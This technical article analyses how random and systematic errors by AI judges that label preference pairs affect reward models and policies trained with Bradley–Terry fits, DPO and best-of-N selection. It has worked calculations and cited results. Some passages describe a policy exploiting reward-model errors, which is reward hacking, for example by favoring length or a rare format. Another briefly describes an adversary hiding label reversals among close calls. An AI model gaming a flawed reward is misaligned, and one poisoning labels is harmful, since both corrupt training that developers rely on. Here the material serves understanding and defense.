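# Random and Systematic Errors by AI Labelers in Preference Training

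## How an AI judge's labels train a policy, and the two kinds of labeling error

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then adjust it through preference training. This last stage uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled to show which response is better. People wrote the first such labels, but a second language model, called the judge, can also write them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. In the same study, human evaluators compared a model trained with AI labels to one trained with human labels and preferred neither overall.

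AI judges sometimes mislabel pairs. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published results in which AI labels disagreed with the reference labels on 15% to about 41% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Crowd workers did no better on one of these benchmarks, disagreeing with the reference labels on 19% to 37% of pairs, so part of the disagreement probably comes from pairs that are hard to judge.

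Training depends on which comparisons the judge mislabels, which an overall error rate doesn't show. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the responses, while systematic errors depend on some feature of the responses, such as their length, their tone, or whether they agree with the user.

### From a verdict to a policy

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Preference training usually starts by drawing two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, which is the model before this training. Lee and colleagues gave their judge a text containing instructions, a few optional worked examples, the pair of responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They then used the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token to produce a soft label, say 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second.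 Other pipelines record only which response the judge preferred.

To turn labels into something a model can learn from, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response *y* to a prompt *x* a number, its reward *r*, and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

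$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The difference in rewards is the pair's margin, in units of log-odds. At a margin of 0, each response is equally likely to win. The better response wins 73% of the time at a margin of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3.

A reward model is a neural network that outputs a score *r*(*x*, *y*) for a response *y* to a prompt *x*. Developers fit it by minimizing −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)) over the dataset, where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the response labeled the winner and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the loser. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

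Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. Since the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was fitted on, the objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

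KL here stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over responses drawn from the new policy. The number β sets how strongly training favors high reward, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call it optimization pressure. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

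The factor *Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal trained policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of β times its reward. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, but theoretical analyses usually use it.

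Best-of-N selection applies a reward without further training. The system draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N means more optimization pressure.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, runs the exact solution backwards. If a policy is the best response to some reward, that reward must equal (1/β) log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a constant for each prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

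$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

DPO papers multiply the penalty by β, so their β is the inverse of the one here. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.5 in their DPO runs, which is an optimization pressure of 2.

Each DPO step raises the probability of the labeled winner and lowers that of the loser, and the change is larger the more the current policy disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that mislabeled pairs are often the ones with the largest disagreement, so wrong labels can have the largest effect. With a separate reward model, label errors distort the reward first and then the policy, whereas in DPO they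 affect the policy directly. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so much of the theory of label errors applies to both.

### What the chance of an error depends on

A label is wrong relative to a standard, which may be a set of gold labels (labels that the experimenters trust) or, in simulations, a gold reward function that they treat as the truth. Random and systematic errors differ in what the chance of a mistake depends on.

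In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) defined the two kinds of error for a related setting, in which a checker marks single answers as right or wrong. Random errors are independent of the question and the answer, given whether the answer is truly correct. Systematic errors are a function of the question and the answer. For example, the checker might accept any output that contains a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi (2026) used the same definition for a survey of 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*. They noted that only systematic errors give a policy something to learn, because it can seek out or steer clear of whatever causes them.

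The definition applies to pairs with little change. An error is random if, given which response is truly better, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on what the responses contain. It is systematic if that chance varies with a feature of the responses, so that the labels favor that feature. Unlike in the checker setting, a preference dataset is often fixed before training starts, so the policy cannot elicit new errors from the judge. However, the reward model has still learned from the judge's errors, and it uses what it learned to score every new response.

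### From uniform flips to an adversary

Uniform flips are the standard example of random error. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each true preference is reversed in the dataset with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, which is less than one half. At one half, the labels would contain no information. Below that, uniform flips weaken the preferences that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers without biasing them toward any feature.

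Real labeling mistakes tend to happen when two responses are close in quality. Gao and colleagues simulated this with a labeler that picks the first response with probability σ((*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)/γ), where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the responses' rewards and a higher γ means a noisier labeler. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a similar scheme for labels that compare one preference pair with another, and describes it as more realistic than uniform noise. Strictly, these errors aren't random, because their probability depends on the reward margin, but they don't favor any feature of the responses. The labeler's formula is a Bradley–Terry model with every reward divided by γ, which leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged. The errors therefore behave much more like random errors than like a preference for long answers.

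Some counts of labeling errors include upsets that the Bradley–Terry model already expects. Under that model, the worse response wins 45% of the time at a margin of 0.2. Gao and colleagues count a label as noise whenever it goes against the gold reward, and on their summarization data a labeler with γ between 0.9 and 1.25 has a noise rate of 20% to 25%. A labeler with γ = 1, which follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, would fall in that range, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues would count none of its labels as flipped.

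Label flips that depend on a feature of the response are a clear example of systematic error. The simulated judge in *ABC-Align* (2026) shows that such errors can occur without random noise. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features of a response. The judge scores responses with the same weights plus a vector of size μ in a different direction, and its labels have no added noise. All its mistakes therefore come from the added vector, and a larger μ produces more of them.

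The worst case is an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) allows for this in its theory, where the reversed labels may be any set, including one that depends on the features of the responses. The paper also proves a limit on detecting reversals from a single label. If the true rewards are known and the label has a 50% prior probability of being reversed, the best possible test still errs with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>|d|</sup>), where *d* is the margin. That is 27% at a margin of 1 and under 1% at a margin of 5, so an adversary could hide reversals more easily among close calls than among clear ones. To steer the policy, it would presumably reverse close calls that share a feature, producing a deliberate systematic error.

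### Consistent judges with random errors

Random and systematic errors are defined by how the labels relate to the responses, not by whether the judge is erratic or consistent.

A judge that always prefers the first response in its prompt can make random or systematic errors, depending on how the developer orders the responses. If the developer shuffles the order for every pair, the better response comes first half the time, so the judge mislabels half of all pairs whatever the responses contain. These errors are random, with a flip rate of one half. The labels carry no information about which response is better, but on average they push the policy in no direction. If the developer instead always lists a newer model's answer first, the labels favor everything distinctive about that model's answers, and the errors are systematic.

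Milder forms of this position bias are common. Lee and colleagues queried their judges twice per pair, swapping the order the second time, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three, did so on 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S on 21% and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, on 56%. On those pairs, the largest model nearly always chose the first position and the smaller two the second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested somewhat newer judges. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which is within the range expected by chance.

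In a small experiment in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, the layout of the prompt made the same habit produce systematic errors. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model classified movie reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It got 100% of the positive reviews right but only 15% of the negative ones, because it favored the letter B. When the researchers swapped the labels, it leaned toward "(B) Negative", and a further test with "(B)" at the top ruled out a preference for the last option. Shuffling the letters from review to review would have spread the errors evenly across positive and negative reviews. The experiment tested classification, but the same reasoning applies when a judge compares two responses.

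Shuffling the display order turns position bias from a systematic error into a random one, but the wrong labels stay in the data. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orderings on 18% of pairs. A label from one random ordering is wrong about half the time on those pairs, so about 9% of all labels would be wrong from this source alone. Lee and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the two orderings, which brings the label on such a pair close to an even split. Another remedy is to add a term for display order to the Bradley–Terry model, an old idea in statistics that *DIAL* (2026) applies to AI judges. The damage is probably smaller than 9% suggests, because position bias is strongest where the two responses are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

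Conversely, a judge's error can be systematic even when no single verdict is predictable. A judge that samples its verdicts may give different verdicts on the same pair of responses, yet pick the longer of two equally good responses six times in ten.

Some papers use "random" and "systematic" in other senses. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as a consistent and predictable deviation, which seems to cover a judge that always picks the first response, even when the order is shuffled. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), "systematic shift noise" moves a graded label one step up or down with equal probability, which is a random error by the definition used here.

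### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. One judge mislabels 20% of pairs regardless of length. A second judge is always right when the longer response is better, but wrong 40% of the time when the shorter one is better. Both judges are 80% accurate, but the longer response wins 50% of the time in the first judge's labels, which is the correct rate, and 70% of the time in the second's. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels can learn to reward length, and a policy trained against that reward model will drift toward longer answers, by an amount that depends on the optimization pressure.

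Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of simulated noise (uniform flips, the close-call labeler, and a labeler whose rewards carry Gaussian noise) and found no significant difference in harm at equal rates. They concluded that only the error rate matters, not the type. But none of the three types follows a feature of the responses, so the result is good evidence that random errors do similar harm but not evidence about systematic ones. When Egashira and colleagues tied errors to features, the outcome of training depended on the pattern of the errors, and the overall rate predicted it poorly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the corresponding argument about human raters, that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label corruption, while systematic noise adds a directional error that standard training does not remove.

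Random errors can do harm even when training tolerates them. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, these errors mostly slowed learning, but they also lowered final accuracy when the training budget was fixed or when training penalized the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

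## What uniform random flips do to a Bradley–Terry fit

Suppose a judge compares responses A and B, and a fault then reverses its label with probability ε, whatever the responses contain. Let *p* be the probability that the label favored A before the fault. The dataset records A as the winner in two cases: the label favored A and stayed as it was, with probability (1−ε)*p*, or it favored B and flipped, with probability ε(1−*p*). The observed probability *q* is their sum, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues start their analysis from the same formula:

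$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *q* − ½ = (1−2ε)(*p* − ½). Flips multiply every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, 1−2ε. That factor is positive as long as ε is below one half, so a response that would win most comparisons without flips still wins most of them.

Log-odds shrink less evenly. Because *q* lies between ε and 1−ε, the observed log-odds cannot exceed log((1−ε)/ε), which is 2.20 at a flip rate of 0.1, 1.39 at 0.2 and 0.41 at 0.4. If ε = 0.2 and a response truly wins 90% of the time, its observed rate is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.74, and its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The worse response now wins 26% of the labels, of which 18 points are flipped wins for the better response and 8 are genuine upsets that were not flipped.

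| True probability | True log-odds | Observed probability (ε = 0.2) | Observed log-odds | Share of log-odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

Random flips reduce the log-odds of close comparisons to about 60% of their original value and remove most of the log-odds of clear wins, so near-certain wins end up looking much like fairly likely ones.

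### A weaker push at the same β

The shrinkage matters because a Bradley–Terry fit turns log-odds into rewards. Among all possible scoring functions, the one that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss gives each pair a margin equal to the log-odds of its labels, a standard result that *Mind the Gap* (2026) restates. Random flips therefore reduce this margin from the true difference in reward to the value in the fourth column of the table.

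Smaller reward differences lead to a smaller change in the policy during training. If the reference policy produces the two responses in the worked case equally often, training at β = 1 gives the better response 90% of their combined probability with clean labels and 74% with labels that include random flips. At β = 2, the figures are 99% and 89%. Flips reduce how much DPO changes the policy in the same way.

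A developer could compensate by raising β. Multiplying it by 2.1 exactly restores the true preference in the worked case. But the same change overshoots on close calls, giving the better response 62% where the true preference is 60%, and undershoots on clear ones, giving it 94% where the true preference is 99%. These errors are small, and a developer who tunes β by checking the quality of the outputs would presumably undo much of the shrinkage without knowing it was there.

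### Why no set of rewards fits the flipped labels

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A is preferred to C equal the log-odds that A is preferred to B plus the log-odds that B is preferred to C. After uniform random flips, the log-odds in the labels generally no longer add this way.

Suppose A truly beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each of these reward gaps is 2.20, so the gap between A and C is 4.39 and A beats C 98.8% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.2), the observed log-odds become 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C, and 1.34 for A over C. No three rewards can reproduce all of these, because the A–C gap would have to equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.09. If the dataset holds equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit has gaps of 0.82 between neighboring responses, which is smaller than the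 flipped labels imply, and 1.64 between A and C, which is larger.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the best compromise in such cases differently, as the least-squares projection of the log-odds onto rewards that do add up, which puts neighboring responses 0.80 apart here. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) drops the logistic curve and instead learns an increasing curve from score differences to winning probabilities, together with the scores. Uniform flips replace the logistic curve with another increasing curve, so a method of this kind could in principle account for them.

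The compromise keeps the order A, B, C because the dataset compares every response with every other equally often. Uneven comparisons can reverse the order. Suppose four responses have true rewards A = 5, B = 4, C = 2 and D = 0, and the dataset compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Clean labels recover the rewards exactly. At ε = 0.2, the observed log-odds are 1.36 for A over D and 0.99 for each of the other two pairs. The fit therefore places A 1.36 above D and B 1.97 above D, although A is the better response. This happens because the cap on log-odds shrinks the single gap of 5 between A and D more than it shrinks the two gaps of 2 between B and D.

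Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a preference dataset typically compares each response only once. The features the reward model uses to score responses are then the only link between most of them, so whether a fit keeps the right order depends on those features.

### What order consistency guarantees

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true reward does, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. Best-of-N selection makes the same choice under any increasing transformation of the true reward. Training with a KL penalty requires more than the correct ranking, because the size of the reward differences also affects the resulting policy.

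Uniform random flips at a rate ε below one half don't change which model agrees most often with the labels. If a fixed model's ranking agrees with clean labels on a share *a* of pairs, it agrees with flipped labels on a share (1−2ε)*a* + ε, which increases with *a*. This result holds even if none of the available models is perfect, but it assumes that there are enough labels to measure agreement accurately and that training maximizes agreement directly.

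The paper's formal guarantee is narrower and, for realistic judges, less useful than the simple agreement argument. Sun and colleagues assume a labeler whose chance of being right rises with the gap in true reward, from one half toward at most one. Uniform flips on top of Bradley–Terry labels satisfy that assumption. Their proposition is that a model that agrees closely enough with the noisy labels also agrees with the true ranking, but the required agreement is always above 85%. No model can agree that often on fresh pairs when the flip rate is 15% or more, and published disagreement rates for AI judges begin at about 15%. The proposition's final bound is also loose, since it guarantees better-than-chance agreement with the true ranking only when the model agrees with more than 98% of the noisy labels.

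The paper's experiments with noisy labels are more informative. Sun and colleagues used open-source reward models as the gold standard to label 40,000 pairs of responses from each of six language models, on two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. The simulated labeler picked the better response with probability σ(*k*Δ*r*), where Δ*r* is the gap in gold reward. Lowering *k* from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers that predict from each response alone whether it won. They scored each model by the gold reward of the response it picked out of 500.

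Bradley–Terry models did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and they generally did better at error rates of around 30% and above. The researchers say this is because a response's average chance of winning is easier to estimate from noisy labels than its chance against one particular opponent. These labels follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, like those of Gao and colleagues' close-call labeler, so they are not uniform flips. The logistic curve was therefore correct for these labels, and the Bradley–Terry models probably fell behind because they had too few of them.

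### The price in labels

Statisticians measure what a label reveals about a margin by its Fisher information. To estimate a margin to a given precision, a developer needs a number of labels inversely proportional to that information. A clean label carries *p*(1−*p*). A flipped label, with ε known, carries a smaller amount, and the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{I_\varepsilon}{I_0} = (1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

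Near a tie, *p* and *q* are both close to one half, and the ratio is (1−2ε)². Flips shrink the signal by a factor of 1−2ε and leave the scatter of the labels unchanged, and the number of labels needed varies inversely with the square of signal over scatter. A developer therefore needs about 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2, 6.3 times as many at 0.3, and 25 times as many at 0.4. At a 20% flip rate, 100,000 labels are as informative as 36,000 clean ones, and at 40% they are as informative as 4,000.

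Flips increase the number of labels needed by more when one response is clearly better. At ε = 0.2, a pair with a true probability of 0.90 needs about 6 times as many labels as it would without flips, and one with 0.99 needs about 46 times as many, because flips are hard to tell apart from the rare upsets that distinguish a very large margin from a large one. The figures for close calls probably matter more in practice, because when Sun and colleagues drew two responses at random for each prompt, the average reward gap was about as small as when they chose two middle-ranked responses out of ten.

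Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same factor by another route. For a corrected version of the DPO loss that uses the known flip rate, they prove that the error in the policy's parameters is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels then takes roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times the data. This compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't show that the extra data is unavoidable, but its agreement with the Fisher calculation suggests that the factor is about right.

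Collecting more labels reduces the scatter of the estimate but not the bias from random flips. In the worked case, an uncorrected fit converges to a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20 as the number of labels grows.

### When a linear fit keeps its direction

Many analyses assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, *r* = θ·φ(*x*, *y*), where φ is the feature vector and θ the weights. The margin of a pair is then θ·*z*, where *z* is the difference between the two feature vectors, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on *z*. If flips only multiply the fitted weights by a common positive factor, the ranking of all responses stays the same and a change in β can compensate for the new scale, but if flips change the direction of the weights, some rankings reverse.

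David Brillinger gave the classical result in 1982, in *A Generalized Linear Model with "Gaussian" Regressor Variables*. When the features follow a normal distribution and the outcome depends on them only through one weighted sum, ordinary least squares recovers the weights up to a constant factor, even though it ignores the true curve linking the sum to the outcome. Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended this in 1989 to convex losses, including logistic loss, and to other distributions whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids.

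If the features are symmetric in the required sense, the best fit to preference labels with uniform flips is a multiple of θ, and the multiple is positive when ε is below one half. Uniform flips don't depend on the features, so all pairs with the same true margin have the same chance of each label. Weights that aren't a multiple of θ can give these pairs different margins, but the differences are unrelated to their labels. Because the loss is convex, replacing each fitted margin with the group's average can't increase the expected loss. The symmetry makes that average proportional to the true margin, so a multiple of θ produces the same margins.

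Recovering the right direction requires enough data, and the data must vary along every feature. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues require the reference policy's responses to vary this way, because the weight of a feature can't be estimated from any number of labels if the responses never differ on it. Luo and colleagues' method starts from an ordinary DPO fit to find and reverse flipped labels, and their proof that it works assumes that this initial fit points in the right direction.

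Without the symmetry, the fitted direction can be wrong. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed this in 2008 for boosters that minimize a convex loss, in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*. Boosters build a classifier by adding up simple rules. For any such booster and any nonzero rate of random label flips, there is a simple dataset that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels but no better than chance from noisy ones.

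A small example in the spirit of their construction shows how this could happen to a reward model. Let the true reward be 5 per unit of quality and 0 per unit of length, and let the dataset contain three kinds of pair:

- In half of the pairs, the better response leads by 1 unit of quality and is 1 unit shorter.
- In a quarter, it leads by 1 unit of quality and is 5 units longer.
- In the remaining quarter, it leads by 20 units of quality and has the same length.

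A Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited clean labels recovers the weights, 5 for quality and 0 for length. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the fitted weights are about 0.08 for quality and 0.13 for length. In the first kind of pair, which makes up half of the data, this fit ranks the longer, worse response slightly higher.

The cap on log-odds causes the reversal. After the random flips, a response that is 20 units better in quality wins only 80% of its labels, so the fit gives quality a small weight. That weight predicts almost no advantage for a response that is 1 unit better, yet such a response also wins almost 80% of its labels. Length is the only other feature that can account for those wins. Pairs that differ by 5 units in length influence the length weight more than pairs that differ by 1 unit, so the length weight comes out positive even though the better response is more often the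 shorter one.

The flips in this example are random and do not favor length. The fitted reward still prefers length because the dataset is lopsided and the reward can't give a 1-unit and a 20-unit lead nearly the same chance of winning. The usual claim that uniform flips introduce no bias toward any feature is true of the labels, but it holds for the fitted reward only when the reward model is flexible enough or the features are close enough to symmetric. A linear reward chosen to agree with as many flipped labels as possible would still rank all three kinds of pair correctly, but that criterion isn't convex and is hard to optimize.

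### Bounds for a finite number of training steps

The results so far describe fits that have converged on large datasets, but fine-tuning usually stops after a limited number of steps. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes this case theoretically for DPO and several related losses.

The setting is simple. Each prompt has two possible answers, and its embedding (the vector that the model computes for the prompt before choosing an answer) belongs to one of two clusters. In one cluster the first answer is better, and in the other the second is. The embeddings lie on a sphere and scatter symmetrically around the center of their cluster. This loosely matches embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose lengths varied by less than 1%. The theorem concerns the risk, which is the share of new prompts on which the trained model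 prefers the wrong answer. With *N* examples, *d* embedding dimensions and a number γ that measures how tightly each cluster is packed, the risk satisfies

$$\mathcal{R} \le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{if}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

with high probability, where *c* is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the bound itself, only in the condition. Below the threshold, flips cost almost nothing, and the threshold moves toward one half as the dataset grows. Solving for *N* shows that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1−2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same price in labels again with an added charge for loosely packed clusters.

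The proof tracks the direction of the fitted weights. The first training step moves the weights along the difference between the average embeddings of the two label groups. Flips at rate ε shorten that difference by a factor of 1−2ε, but the direction stays nearly correct because the scatter around each center is symmetric and averages out. Im and Li then show that the direction can turn only slightly if training stops early.

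Near ε = ½, the average risk approaches one half along a nearly straight line. Reversing every label exactly reverses the fitted model's preferences, so the average risk at flip rate 1−ε is one minus the average risk at ε. The average risk is therefore exactly one half at ε = ½, and its curve has an inflection point there.

Im and Li also analyze labels from a close-call labeler like Gao and colleagues', with uncertainty ω. They convert ω into an equivalent flip rate and obtain the same results with corrections on the order of 1/*d*, where *d* is the model's dimension. These corrections are negligible for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

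The theorem's constants are too large for its guarantee to apply to a real dataset. Its formal version requires cos φ < 1/5, where φ is half the angle between the two cluster centers, and tan φ ≤ √(log *N*). Both conditions can hold only when *N* exceeds about 26 billion. The theorem is better read as a prediction about the shape of the curve, which Im and Li tested on much smaller datasets.

In simulations with 512 dimensions and 200 to 2,000 examples, accuracy stayed close to its clean level at low flip rates and then fell roughly linearly. It held up longer with more data or tighter clusters. All the weights of Llama-3.1-8B were then fine-tuned on two sets of statements from Anthropic's model evaluations. The distance between the two average embeddings was 5.1 for the set about removing safety precautions and 18.3 for the set about acausal trade, an idea from decision theory. Accuracy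 on the better-separated set survived higher flip rates. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets more widely than the base version and was also more robust, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust. The amount of random error a dataset can tolerate therefore depends partly on the model trained on it.

Im and Li expect their theorem to carry over when each example has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε, but this can't be true for every pattern of flip rates. The proof relies on the scatter averaging out regardless of which labels flipped, and it won't average out if flips are more common on one side of a cluster, for instance among prompts whose better answer is short.

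## What random label errors cost in measured results

In theory, random label errors do little harm at low rates and far more as the rate approaches one half. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2024 by running preference training on labels with known amounts of noise. They used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preferences and treated its scores as the gold reward. The reference policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model, which is small by current standards. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. A simulated labeler then picked a winner in each pair, with an error rate between 5% and 50%. After DPO training on these labels, they measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response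 had a higher gold reward than the reference policy's.

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues warn that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but that figure applies only at the noisy end of the range. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30. The trained policy won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise but fewer than half at 50%, so training on pure noise made the model worse than not training it.

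The curve probably steepens because the number of labels needed to make up for random errors grows faster as the flip rate rises. For close calls, raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes less than half of the information the labels still carry, while raising it from 30% to 40% removes three quarters.

The three kinds of simulated noise (uniform flips, close-call errors and Gaussian noise in the rewards) did similar harm at equal rates, but they responded differently to filtering. The researchers discarded every pair whose two gold rewards were too close together. At one setting, they kept only pairs in which the better response had at least an 80% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. This removed more than half of the data but raised the win rate for the close-call and Gaussian labelers at every noise rate, because those labelers make most of their mistakes on the discarded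 pairs. Filtering didn't help with uniform flips, since the remaining pairs had the same share of errors as the full set. A threshold of 99% left too little data and hurt the results for all three.

This filter relied on the gold reward, which a developer working with an AI judge doesn't have. The developer would have to estimate how close the two responses in each pair are, perhaps from the judge's probabilities, and would probably gain less. Stronger regularization didn't replace the filter, since raising the KL penalty generally failed to reduce the harm, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the win rate.

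### Random ratings and shifted ratings

Some datasets record how strongly the labeler preferred a response. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on one of these, HelpSteer2, whose human ratings run in seven steps from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns a reward for each response and the thresholds that divide reward differences into the seven ratings. To simulate noise, they replaced some of the ratings with random draws from the seven. They then tested the reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model ranks the better response higher. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either.

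Replacing a label with a random rating does about half the damage of flipping it, because a random rating is as likely to be right as wrong. The second column of the table makes the results comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

| Ratings replaced at random | Roughly equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
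| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The reward model stayed well above chance on RewardBench even when three quarters of its ratings were random. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 may be partly due to variation between training runs, since the RM-Bench score didn't fall at that level.

The paper's "systematic shift noise", which moves a rating one step up or down at random, had little effect even when applied to every rating, with a RewardBench score of 0.846 and an RM-Bench score of 0.647. At lower rates, the RewardBench score varied between 0.808 and 0.829 with no clear trend. A one-step move can't reverse a preference. At worst, it turns a slight preference (+1) into a tie (0) or a tie into a slight preference, so the ratings keep nearly all of their information about which response is better.

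Consistent errors can be just as harmless. If a judge scored every response one point too high, the difference between any two responses would stay the same. If it exaggerated every preference by one step, it would still pick the same winners, and the learned thresholds could adjust. A reward model learns from differences between responses, so a consistent error does serious harm only when it favors some responses over others.

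### How optimization finds chance errors

A reward model's accuracy is averaged over all test pairs, but a policy trained on it moves toward the responses with the highest rewards. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of response, the error barely lowers its average accuracy but can lead the policy to produce that kind of response most of the time.

Random flips can create an error that a policy can exploit, even though they favor no feature on average, because some features benefit by luck in any one dataset. Suppose that five pairs in a dataset each contain a response in an unusual format, and that this response is always the worse one. If 25% of labels are flipped, there is about a 10% chance that the labels prefer it in at least three of the five pairs. With 50 such pairs, the chance that they prefer it in most of them would be less than one in 10,000. Random errors therefore average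 out for common features but not for rare ones, and a large dataset contains many rare features. After training, the reward model gives the same undeserved bonus to every new response with a feature that benefited by luck, so a policy can exploit the error just as it would exploit a systematic one.

A small calculation shows the effect. Let the gold rewards of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward model score them all correctly. One response in 200 has the unusual format. Its gold reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 5. The response chosen by best-of-N selection then has these average gold rewards:

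| N | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold reward | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

At N = 1,024, almost every batch contains a response in the unusual format, and that response always wins. The learned reward keeps rising as N increases. The reward model is still 99.5% accurate on random pairs, because only one pair in a hundred includes such a response and the model misjudges half of those pairs.

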